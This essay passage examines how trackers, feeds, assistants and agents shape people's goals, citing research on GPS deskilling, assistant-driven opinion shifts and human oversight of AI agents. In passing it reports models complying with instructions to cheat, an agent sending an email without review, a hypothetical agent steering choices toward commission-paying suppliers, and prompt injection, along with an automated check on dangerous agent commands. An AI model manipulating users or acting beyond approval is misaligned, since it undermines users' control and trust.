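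One reply is that people adopt scores deliberately, to serve ends they endorse. "Walk another 2,000 steps" is easier to follow than "be healthier". Dena Bravata and colleagues reviewed 26 studies in *Using Pedometers to Increase Physical Activity and Improve Health* (2007) and found that people who used a pedometer raised their activity by about 27 per cent. Having a step goal was an important predictor of the increase. A person who knows she needs a crude target and picks one is using her competence well and, in Sunstein's terms, has accepted help with means.

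Nguyen's own work on games supports part of this reply. In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), he argues that players take on an arbitrary goal, such as getting a ball through a hoop, for the sake of the struggle, and drop it when the game ends. Narrow goals can therefore be harmless or even valuable if people can set them aside.

The same test seems right for the tracker. The score still serves the woman's goals if she would cheerfully miss her target to go swimming or get some sleep. If she wouldn't, having chosen it freely in January is a weak defence. There is also some evidence that a score changes the activity. *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (Jordan Etkin, 2016) reports six experiments in which people who had their walking, reading or other activities measured did more of them but enjoyed them less, and were less inclined to continue. Losing enjoyment isn't value capture, but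 it is a drawback that the step count doesn't record.

### Feeds that rank by engagement

The wearer and the maker of a tracker roughly agree about its purpose, but such agreement is doubtful with a recommendation feed. Someone who opens a social media app on the bus often has no goal beyond passing the time, and the software ranks posts by the platform's objective.

Twitter, now called X, published a version of its objective in spring 2023. For each post, a model estimated the probability that a user would like it, reply to it, report it and so on. The software multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report −369.

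On likes and replies alone, a friend's holiday photograph with a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 0.5 per cent chance of a reply would score 0.5 × 0.20 + 13.5 × 0.005, or about 0.17. An insult aimed at a politician, with a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 3 per cent chance of a reply, would score about 0.43 and rank above the photograph. A reply saying "this is disgraceful" counts as much as one saying "thank you".

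A driver using a navigation app at least chooses the destination, but Twitter chose the whole objective of its ranking system, which counts a reply as worth 27 likes because of what replies do for the company.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, compares this kind of ranking with what users say they want. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users and collected posts from two versions of each person's timeline, one ranked by the algorithm and one listing the newest posts from accounts the person followed. They then asked the users about the posts, so they did not have to infer preferences from clicks.

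Of the political posts the algorithm selected, 62 per cent expressed anger and 46 per cent were hostile to the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 per cent in the chronological list. Users said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer those posts to the chronological ones. They slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, so engagement is some guide to what people want. It seems to mislead mainly where people react strongly to things they would rather not see.

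The platforms' defence is that people's statements are unreliable too, since many of us say we want documentaries and then watch something else. This is less of a problem in the study by Milli's group, which asked people about particular posts they had just read. Its results suggest a better objection to ranking by stated preference. When the group reordered the posts by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but users may also have seen fewer posts from people they disagree with. Somebody would have to decide whether that was acceptable, and it isn't obvious that the user should be the only one with a say.

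### Assistants that start work unasked

Chatbots used to begin work only when someone typed a request. In September 2025 OpenAI released a preview of ChatGPT Pulse, which does research overnight and presents the results as cards in the morning. It chooses topics based on the user's past conversations, her feedback and, if she turns on access, her email and calendar. The cards might include restaurant suggestions for an upcoming trip or a draft agenda for a meeting.

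Pulse influences what a user thinks about, though it would be odd to complain that it tells her things she didn't think to ask for, since she turned it on for that purpose. If it shows her a card about marathon training because she once asked about running shoes, she may spend the week considering a marathon.

Researchers have studied proactive help most carefully in programming. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), Kevin Pu and colleagues built an assistant that watched a programmer's activity in the editor and offered help unprompted. Eighteen people tried three versions: one that only answered prompts, one that stepped in by itself, and one that stepped in and showed what it was doing and where. Both proactive versions made people more efficient than the version that waited. They also interrupted people's work, though less when the assistant's activity was visible. The researchers found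 trade-offs in participants' control, their sense that the code was theirs, and their understanding of it.

The study is small, and its participants already had a task. The assistant could mistime its help or misread what they were doing, but it didn't propose that they write a different program. The study is therefore better evidence about interruptions than about products like Pulse, which can suggest something the user hadn't planned to do.

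A standard design rule, which goes back at least to Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), is that software should interrupt when the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm. Suppose a suggestion saves a user five minutes if she wants it and takes her half a minute to read either way. It is worth showing if the chance that she wants it is above 10 per cent. Now suppose the company earns a commission whenever she accepts, and its software counts that as equal to another five minutes saved. The threshold falls to 5 per cent. A suggestion she has a 7 per cent chance of wanting will now appear, although on average it takes more of her time than it saves, and she would notice only that suggestions appear slightly more often.

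### Offering a goal and setting one

Software doesn't set a person's goals the way a programmer sets a machine's, because the person still has to adopt them. But the less her own judgement explains what she ends up pursuing, the closer the software comes to setting her goals rather than offering them. The role of her judgement is hard to observe directly. It is easier to check who asked for the proposal, what alternatives she could see, who profits, and whether she can easily refuse.

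| | Who asked | Visible alternatives | Who profits | Refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A restaurant from Ask Maps | She did, in vague terms | A handful of places, and the rest of the map if she looks | The restaurant; Google said in March that payment did not affect suggestions | She asks again or searches for herself |
| A daily step target | She chose to wear the tracker, but may not have chosen the number | Usually one number | The maker, if she keeps wearing it | She ignores it or changes it, unless she has come to care about it |
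| A feed ranked by engagement | She opened the app and asked for nothing in particular | Endless posts in one order | The platform, which sells her attention to advertisers | Easy for one post, harder for the ranking |
| A morning briefing | She switched it on, and the software picks the topics | A few cards | The company, if she keeps subscribing | She doesn't read it |

None of these criteria is decisive alone. A smoke alarm goes off without anyone asking, offers only one course of action and earned its maker a profit, but it doesn't impose a goal on people, because they already wanted to be safe from fire. The criteria matter most when a suggestion gives the person a goal they didn't have before. Companies can also profit from giving good advice, as guidebook publishers do. Profit matters when the company earns more from one suggestion than from another and the user can't tell.

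Counting the alternatives is as poor a test here as it was with routes. A company could find out more by showing the same two restaurants to a large group of people in random order. If 70 per cent choose the wine bar when it is first and 30 per cent when it is second, the order changed the choice of at least 40 per cent of them. If the figures were 52 and 48, the company could say with some confidence that it was offering people a choice.

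Refusal is the easiest criterion for companies to meet formally, because users can dismiss almost any suggestion. The woman in her kitchen at 11.40 can take off her tracker whenever she likes, but she may no longer want to, just as the driver has come to prefer the motorway.

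## What reliance does to people's ability to choose

A driver may also follow her navigation app because years of following its directions have left her unable to find her own way home. She is still free to ignore the app, but that freedom is worth less than it was when she installed it.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari builds a general warning on this example in Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, an interview about his book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018). His argument has four steps:

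1. People find that an algorithm's recommendations are better, on average, than their own choices.
2. They therefore follow more of them.
3. The less they decide for themselves, the less able they are to do it.
4. They can still refuse a recommendation, but they have lost the judgement they would need to refuse it sensibly.

Harari says that after a couple of years with Google Maps, a driver no longer knows her city. In theory she still decides, but "in practice this authority has been shifting to the algorithm". The argument is stronger if the advice is good, because people soon stop following bad advice. Harari is happy to delegate some things, such as driving, where he expects computers to prevent perhaps 90 per cent of traffic accidents. But he objects to letting algorithms decide what people study, where they live, whom they marry and how they vote.

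Google Maps is a weak example of how reliance can harm people's ability to choose their own goals. A driver who has forgotten the streets has lost a skill for getting to her destination, but she may still know exactly where she wants to go. Someone who can't decide whom to marry without asking software has lost some of her ability to choose goals, which includes working out what she wants and noticing when it has changed. A person could lose the ability to navigate and still be able to choose her goals, so evidence about GPS can't show whether relying on software for decisions like marriage weakens that ability.

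### GPS and spatial memory

Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove at least four days a week in Montreal. They estimated each person's lifetime hours of GPS use, then tested their spatial memory in two virtual mazes.

In one maze, 12 paths led out from a platform surrounded by landmarks, and participants learned which path in each pair had an object at the end. The researchers then put the paths into new pairs. Participants who had learned that the object lay just to the right of the pyramids could still find it, but those who had only learned to go left on seeing the pyramids tended to go wrong.

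About three years later, the researchers invited all 50 back, and 13 came. The table gives some of the correlations with GPS use. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 means a perfect inverse relationship, with scores falling as GPS use rose.

| What the test measured | Lifetime hours of GPS use and score (50 drivers) | Hours of GPS use since the first test and change in score (13 drivers) |
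|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in the new pairs, first trial | −0.22 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Finding objects in the new pairs, second trial | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.68 |
| Drawing a map of the other maze | −0.22 | −0.52 |
| Number of landmarks used in the other maze | −0.21 | −0.32 |
| Trials needed to learn the 12-path maze | −0.06 (not significant) | 0.12 (not significant) |

Among the 50 drivers, the effects are small. A correlation of −0.22 means GPS use accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in scores. The correlations among the 13 are larger but very imprecise, and the confidence interval for the largest runs from −0.91 to −0.10. The two sets of results also don't match well, since GPS use went with worse scores on the first trial in one and on the second trial in the other.

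People with poor spatial memory might use GPS more, which would produce the same correlations even if GPS did no harm. Dahmani and Bohbot think this is unlikely because heavy users did not rate their sense of direction as worse than other people's. But those ratings were a poor guide to performance. They were unrelated to scores in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly did worse once the pairs had changed. A driver could therefore rely on GPS because of a weak spatial memory and still think her sense of direction was fine. Dahmani and Bohbot warn against strong conclusions and ask for a larger study.

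Experiments give firmer evidence about single journeys. Toru Ishikawa and colleagues had three groups walk six routes. One group used GPS, another used a map, and an experimenter had shown the third the way once. Dahmani and Bohbot report that the GPS group was worse than the third group at pointing back to the start and drawing the route. They report similar results from an experiment by Burnett and Lee. According to *Smartphones and Cognition* (2017), half the drivers in that experiment studied a map of a virtual neighbourhood for as long as they liked and then found their own way, while the others had 20 seconds with the map and then followed spoken directions. The first group's extra time with the map could therefore explain some of the difference.

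For *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*, Javadi, Emo and colleagues (2017) taught 24 people their way around Soho in London, then scanned their brains the next day while they watched films of ten walks through it. Participants chose which way to turn on five of the walks, and pressed whichever button the researchers told them to on the other five. When they were choosing, activity in the right posterior hippocampus, part of a region important for spatial memory, was higher when the street they had just entered had more streets leading off it than the one before, and lower when it had fewer. At detours, activity in part of the prefrontal cortex increased with the number of streets they had to consider. Neither pattern appeared when they were following instructions.

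Everyone did both tasks, and the researchers varied which routes went with which task, so the instructions very probably caused the difference. But the study covers only about 45 minutes of film, watched in a scanner, and ignoring side streets during that time doesn't show that people are losing their ability to find their way.

There is good evidence that people learn less about a route when they follow directions, but much weaker evidence that their navigation skill fades. *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) reported that there was still little research on how using GPS relates to people's ability to navigate without it.

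### Doctors working without their AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill now comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four centres in Poland that had started using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The doctors used it for only some patients, and the researchers looked at how well they did without it.

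In the three months before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 per cent among the 648 patients they examined without AI. That is 6 fewer patients in every 100 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were experienced, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

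This was an observational study, so the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers didn't record. The centres also carried out many more colonoscopies in the second period, and tired doctors may miss more. Only 19 doctors took part, but the study measured their real work on more than 1,400 patients. If AI did cause the drop, then within three months it had weakened a skill that took the doctors years to build.

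A doctor who finds fewer growths by herself is also less able to check the AI's work. Buijsman and colleagues argue that AI systems are already hard to check. A radiologist can see when a patient hasn't held her breath during a scan, and knows that this will spoil the image. But an AI system's wrong answers usually look just like its right ones, so people can't tell when to stop relying on it and think for themselves. They end up trusting it too much or too little, and if their own skill also declines, they catch even fewer of its mistakes.

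This argument applies unevenly to navigation. A barrier across the road is a clear sign that the map is out of date, but nothing on the road or the screen would alert the driver to a bad value of *w*, the dollar amount the app assigns to a minute of her time.

Some of the evidence for long-term deskilling is also weaker than it first appears. Buijsman and colleagues cite financial professionals who said they knew less about their customers' data as they came to rely on AI, but these were self-reports. They also cite students who gave better feedback on each other's work with an AI tool and did significantly worse once they lost it. Most people do worse without a useful tool, so the drop would show a lost skill only if the students did worse than they had before they first used the tool.

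### Values that change unnoticed

Harari's larger claim is about people's goals, and the second half of Buijsman and colleagues' argument comes close to it. They say that working with an AI system can change a person's opinions and values, often without her noticing, and that some of these changes last. She can judge whether a new value fits who she is only if she can become aware of it, so over many interactions she may end up with values that are not authentically hers.

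Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant built on a language model that favoured one side. Those people were more likely to argue for that side, and to agree with it in a survey afterwards. Only 10 per cent noticed the slant when it matched their existing opinion, and 30 per cent when it didn't.

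The evidence that such changes last is weaker. Vicente and Matute (2023) gave people a biased AI system to help them classify medical images, and they kept making errors in the same direction after the system was taken away. But the participants did only one further task, as Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge, and misreading an image is not a change of values. An opinion about social media is closer to a value, but changing that opinion is still very different from changing what one wants out of life.

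The evidence also doesn't fully support the conclusion. Buijsman and colleagues count a changed value as authentic only if the person could, in principle, become aware of the change. The people in Jakesch's experiment didn't notice the assistant's slant, but they could have learned of it by being told. If failing to notice were enough to make a value inauthentic, many of the values people absorb from their parents and friends would be inauthentic too. The argument therefore best supports telling people how an assistant leans, so that they can decide whether they agree.

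### When an assistant only does what people want

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an assistant can cause this problem even if it has no agenda and tries only to do what its user wants. They argue that AI systems can reshape what people intend, and that people have no biological or psychological mechanisms to protect them from losing their agency. A system that aims only to satisfy intentions has no separate reason to preserve people's ability to form them. They also show agency loss in simple simulations in which a program learns to recommend actions.

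Suppose a woman asks an assistant every Friday where to eat. It recommends the kind of restaurant she has enjoyed most so far. She enjoys the meal, which makes the assistant more likely to recommend something similar next time. After a year she has had 50 good dinners, all of which she wanted, and has hardly thought about what else she might like.

People have some protection against being steered. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied *reactance*, a person's urge to resist when someone seems to be restricting their freedom. But reactance depends on feeling pressure, and a good restaurant recommendation from an AI doesn't feel like pressure, so reactance may offer little protection here.

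A defender of intent alignment can also reply that most people want to stay capable of running their own lives, so an assistant that had learned this and still weakened that ability would not be doing what they want. This reply is good in theory, but it requires the assistant to give some weight to a lasting wish that the user isn't thinking about when she asks for something else. An assistant that learns mainly from whether she liked each answer will give that wish very little weight.

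Mitelut and colleagues propose evaluating how interactions with AI will affect people's future agency, and they think AI systems will increasingly have to make these evaluations because people can't. This remedy is awkward because an assistant that refuses to suggest a restaurant to a woman on the grounds that she needs practice at choosing has overruled her about her own evening.

### What people ask Claude to decide

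*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of lost control in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The researchers used Claude models to rate the conversations so that people would not have to read them.

They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm:

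- **Reality distortion:** Claude might give someone false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against her.
- **Value judgement distortion:** someone leaves moral judgements to Claude, such as whether she is a good person.
- **Action distortion:** someone leaves decisions or actions that depend on her values to Claude, such as what to write to her partner.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives a rate of 1 in 6,000 for action distortion. Rates varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development.

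Most people asked Claude directly for a verdict or a script and usually accepted what they got. Some sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back upset, saying the words hadn't been their own. The researchers found signs of this kind of harm in 0.018 per cent of conversations, which is probably an underestimate, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

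In a separate collection of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when people had visibly acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A company that trained an assistant on thumbs-up ratings alone could therefore make the problem worse. The researchers also tested a model that scores answers for use in training. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't much change how often answers were disempowering.

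These results come from an AI rater whose accuracy is hard to judge. It came within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. A rater that always answered "mild" would come within one level on every conversation except the severe ones. The share of user-rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't say whether Claude changed, its users changed, or different people started leaving ratings.

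The study supports Harari only in showing that some people already ask software to settle the kinds of question he worries about. It can't show that asking makes them less able to choose, because it looks at single conversations rather than following people over time. Its definition also deliberately concerns what happens to a person in a given situation, not what she is capable of. As with GPS, the cause could run the other way, since people who already find decisions overwhelming have more reason to ask for help.

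### Scoring the assistants

Another approach is to test how assistants respond when people try to hand over too much. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours, using 500 simulated user messages for each. One AI model wrote the messages, and another scored each answer out of ten, deducting points for faults. For instance, if a student asks for hints, the assistant loses seven points for giving the full answer and four more for asking no guiding questions.

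| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of something like money | 42% |
| Correcting misinformation | Includes one false statement in a long paragraph | 40% |
| Deferring important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision and promises to act on the answer | 39% |
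| Encouraging learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 34% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Asks the assistant to be, say, her boyfriend or financial adviser | 33% |

When asked about a major life decision, the models typically expressed some hesitation and then recommended what to do. Anthropic's models averaged 60 per cent on this test, OpenAI's 26 and xAI's 18. Anthropic's models were the most supportive of agency overall but the worst at respecting unusual values, on which they scored 25 per cent.

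Newer models were not reliably better. Several of the newest asked clarifying questions far more often, scoring between 62 and 81 per cent. But Claude models' scores on social boundaries fell from about 90 per cent in one generation to between 12 and 24 per cent in the next. The most recent models tested were GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, all from the summer of 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what assistants do now.

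The researchers also had 468 people rate 900 of the answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the AI scorer's agreement with the average person was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. This suggests that the scorer is reasonably consistent and that people disagree a good deal about what supporting someone's agency means.

The six behaviours also require different responses to the user. An assistant scores well on unusual values by going along with the user, and on major decisions by declining to do what the user asked. A woman who has already thought hard about two jobs and wants a blunt opinion would get less help from a high-scoring assistant. Sturgeon and colleagues say that developers should not treat the scores as a target, and that finding out what effect these behaviours have would require trials with real people.

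### What people gain by handing things over

Losing a skill can be worthwhile if relying on a tool gives a person more options. Suppose a driver can comfortably reach 40 places she might want to visit without an app, and 400 with one. After years of relying on the app, she can reach only 30 without it, a quarter fewer than before. Even if the app fails on one day in 100, the number of places she can reach averages about 396, almost ten times the original 40.

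Sharma and colleagues take much the same view. In their example, someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill without being disempowered. Anthropic says in its summary of their study that AI's influence on people's personal lives is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

Relying on a tool is harder to justify if a single failure can be disastrous, a risk that the tool's average performance over many days doesn't show. Inuit travellers in northern Canada have traditionally found their way by wind, snowdrifts and stars. Dahmani and Bohbot note that the direct route on a GPS device is rarely the best one there, because it doesn't account for safety, and that relying heavily on the device can be life-threatening if it breaks.

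Disabled travellers often have the most to gain. Google Maps has offered wheelchair-accessible public transport routes since 2018, and other apps read out street names and junctions to blind pedestrians. Delegating this part of a journey can give people more goals to choose from. Someone who can check in advance that every station on her route has step-free access, for example, may be able to consider a job across town that she would once have ruled out.

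This defence is less convincing when people let an assistant choose their goals. A driver who no longer has to study maps can spend the time deciding where to go. Someone who asks an assistant whether to leave her husband also saves time, but she needed to do at least some of that thinking herself. An assistant could still help by asking her questions or setting out what she has already told it.

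Heavy reliance alone doesn't show whether an AI is serving a person's goals or setting them. Sharma and colleagues' most severe level of reliance is for people who can't function without AI, and a woman with memory loss might well belong there. If she asks an assistant every morning what she had planned for that day, she depends on it completely, but the plans are still her own.

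## How people keep control after delegating

A person can depend heavily on an assistant and still be in charge of it, as long as she can tell it what she wants and correct its mistakes. The woman who asked an AI agent to book her a conference trip for under $900 can keep control by stating the goal and any rules for reaching it, limiting what the agent may do, approving its steps, interrupting it, or undoing the result.

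### Ten levels of automation

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who studied how people work with automated systems, ranked ways of sharing a decision in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). Their scale has ten levels:

1. The person does everything herself.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
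5. It carries out its suggestion if she approves.
6. It gives her a limited time to veto the suggestion, then acts.
7. It acts, then always tells her.
8. It acts, and tells her if she asks.
9. It acts, and tells her if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores her.

A navigation app that shows three routes is at level 3, and an agent that books a flight, then sends the receipt, is at level 7. According to *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), Parasuraman's group argued that the right level depends on the function, not on the system as a whole. For example, the woman could let her agent compare flights at level 8 but keep payment at level 5.

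The scale begins once there is a task to do, so it doesn't show who chose the goal. A phone that suggests a restaurant, for example, is only at level 4.

Her five ways of keeping control fit the scale roughly like this:

| What she does | What she needs | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| States a goal or rules | To know what she wants and be able to say it | Before the scale begins |
| Sets limits | To foresee what the agent might do | Lets her choose a level for each kind of action |
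| Approves steps | Time, and enough knowledge to judge each step | Level 5 |
| Interrupts | To notice a problem in time | Level 6, or higher if the task has many steps |
| Undoes the result | To find out what happened, and a result that she can reverse | Level 7 and above |

Setting goals and limits takes effort before the agent starts, when the user knows least about what it will do. Approving its actions and interrupting it require her attention while it works. She can undo its actions afterwards, but at levels 8 and 9 she may not learn of a mistake until it is too late to fix.

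### Rules, examples and broad goals

How a person states a goal can affect what she is willing to ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had 597 people report ten die rolls that nobody else could see. They earned one cent per point, so honest reports brought in 35 cents on average and ten sixes brought in 60. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the others instructed a machine to do it:

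| Method | What people did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Rules | Chose which number the machine should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or all-sixes record to train the machine | About 50% |
| Broad goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

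In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same.

Köbis and colleagues think that people cheat less when cheating would make them see themselves as dishonest. Someone who cheats by writing rules has to tell the machine to report a six when the roll is a two. Someone using the dial can ask for more profit without telling the machine to misreport a roll.

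The 15 per cent figure may exaggerate the difference, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, and a person who moved it one notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. But the main results also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported, so the scoring can't explain the whole difference.

People now usually instruct AI in ordinary language, and here the results were less alarming. About a quarter of instructions asked for some cheating, much as with rules, and the study found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked other people. But when an instruction asked for full cheating, the machines nearly always complied, while about half of the human agents reported honestly even though they were paid to comply. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are too old to show how current ones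 would respond. A strongly worded ban on cheating at this particular task reduced cheating the most, but someone has to foresee each kind of cheating to write such a ban.

A broad goal can reduce a person's control and also make it easier for her not to know what she has asked for. If a woman tells her agent to get the lowest fare, she never has to decide whether it should claim a student discount she isn't entitled to. A rule against false claims would prevent the agent from claiming it, but she would have to think of the rule first.

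### Which actions people want to limit

The same difficulty applies to limits. The woman never told the agent not to charge her employer's card because she hadn't imagined it might. Companies can help by asking in advance about the kinds of actions people usually want to control.

People's willingness to delegate to AI can depend on how much it would do. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people how three AI advisers answered everyday dilemmas, then asked which adviser, if any, they would use for new tasks. Across the same six tasks, which included responding to an apology and screening job applicants, people rejected all three advisers in 12 per cent of choices when they would only be asking for advice and in 38 per cent when the adviser would act for them. The figure was 27 per cent for drafting messages that they could edit before sending,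 though the situations were different. The choices were hypothetical, and even when the adviser would act for them, people accepted one of the three more often than not.

People also seem to want different things from an adviser and an agent. When choosing whom to ask about a dilemma, they most often picked the adviser that appealed to their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. That preference disappeared when they chose advisers to handle the new tasks. This makes sense, because a person can learn from an adviser who disagrees with her and still do what she likes. But people hadn't seen how the advisers would handle the new tasks, which could also explain the change.

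How much people want to delegate also depends on the subject of the task. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person said how much of one task in each area they would want AI to do if it could do the whole task. The table shows the average answers for three of the areas, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

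| Area | Wanted AI to do none of the task | Wanted AI to do all of it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10% | 21% | 2.40 |
| Personal finance | 19% | 17% | 2.07 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 32% | 10% | 1.51 |

People disagreed about how much AI should do in personal finance, so a single default would suit many of them badly. They wanted the AI to do more if they trusted it more, and less if they worried that their lives would become less fulfilling. Worries about privacy made no detectable difference once Wheeler and colleagues accounted for the other answers.

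The study describes what people wanted as "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and a person stays involved or has the final say. One respondent wanted the AI to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Of the usable written answers from people open to some automation, 48 per cent asked for AI to carry out the task, 66 per cent asked for it to help or work alongside them, and 26 per cent asked for both. Only 9 per cent explicitly asked to review, approve or override what it did. This is weak evidence that people want the final say, though they may have taken it for granted, since the question was about how the AI should do the task.

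An experiment by Pochampally and colleagues suggests that people want to keep control after delegating. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. Afterwards, they rated their preference for approving important actions at 4.6 out of 5. They did not want to approve everything, though. Their wish for the agent to ask first averaged 2.85 for finding a deadline in a folder, but 4.65 for writing and sending an email to a professor.

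All 20 students complained that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first, though most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*, meaning that a person regrets an agent's action because she wouldn't have authorized it, even if the agent did it well. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review. On the scale, the students had asked for level 7 but later realized they wanted level 5.

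Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want to approve an agent's actions more when those actions affect someone else and can't be undone than when the stakes are high. The students were much less concerned about having the agent check which assignment to hand in, even though the stakes were higher. But in that task the agent only identified the file, so the students could still check its answer before submitting anything. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of irreversibility from the effect of the agent acting rather than advising.

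### Approving every step

Approval works only if people read what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its requests to act. That rate could be reasonable, since most of the actions are probably safe.

Anthropic commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a session, the test replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

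An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring human approval as well would have added very little.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the results to justify making the automated check the default. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe, but points out that the check missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He worries most about *prompt injection*, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads.

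Anthropic said in October that it would soon make the check the default in most of its Claude apps for individuals and teams. The published figures come from coding, where a trained system can often recognize a dangerous command. Recognizing that a hotel is too far from the woman's friends requires knowing why she is going.

Claude Code's users were much more critical of the agent's plans, rejecting 39 per cent of them. Some probably wanted only a small change, but this suggests that people use their judgement when asked about what they want done. The woman would likely have more control if she checked one plan listing the flights, hotel, total cost and card than if she approved 20 separate clicks.

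### Formal and real authority

Even a person who reads every proposal may not know enough to judge them all. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole analysed this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A manager has formal authority over a subordinate's proposals. But if she knows nothing about the options, choosing one herself could turn out badly, so she will usually approve what a well-informed subordinate recommends.

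Suppose the woman is in charge of 1,000 decisions a year at work and an AI agent makes proposals for them. She knows enough to judge 10 per cent of them independently, and the agent has a proposal in 95 per cent of cases, whether or not she knows enough:

- She decides 100 herself.
- In 855 of the other 900, the agent has a proposal and she approves it.
- In the remaining 45, neither of them has a good option, so nothing happens.

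Her name is on every decision, but about 86 per cent of them (0.9 × 0.95) are in effect the agent's.

If the agent's goals match hers exactly, this does her no harm, because she would have chosen the same things with more time. But suppose only 60 per cent of its proposals are the best for her, and the others favour suppliers that pay its maker a commission. She approves all 855 because she can't tell them apart, and 342 of them serve the maker's interests instead of hers.

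If she studies one more decision before approving it, she improves the result only when the agent would have had no proposal or a bad one. On the same numbers, that happens 5 per cent of the time with an agent that shares her interests, so studying is rarely worthwhile. It happens 43 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95 × 0.6) with the agent that favours suppliers that pay a commission. So she has the most reason to check when their interests differ, but she may not know that they do. A company could win her trust with good proposals and introduce the commission later.

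Formal authority still partly protects a person who delegates to an AI agent, because she can refuse its proposals. If a bad proposal harms her as much as a good one helps her, she should refuse all the proposals she can't judge once fewer than half of them are good. A company that wants her to keep approving its agent's proposals therefore has to make sure enough of them are good. She can also dismiss the agent, as long as she finds out how it has been treating her and has an alternative.

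Aghion and Tirole found that closely supervised employees have less reason to look for good ideas, because they expect the boss to overrule them. An AI agent need not lose interest in this way, so checking its proposals has one less drawback, although it still takes the user's time.

### Interrupting and undoing

Some people stop approving each step and watch the agent instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

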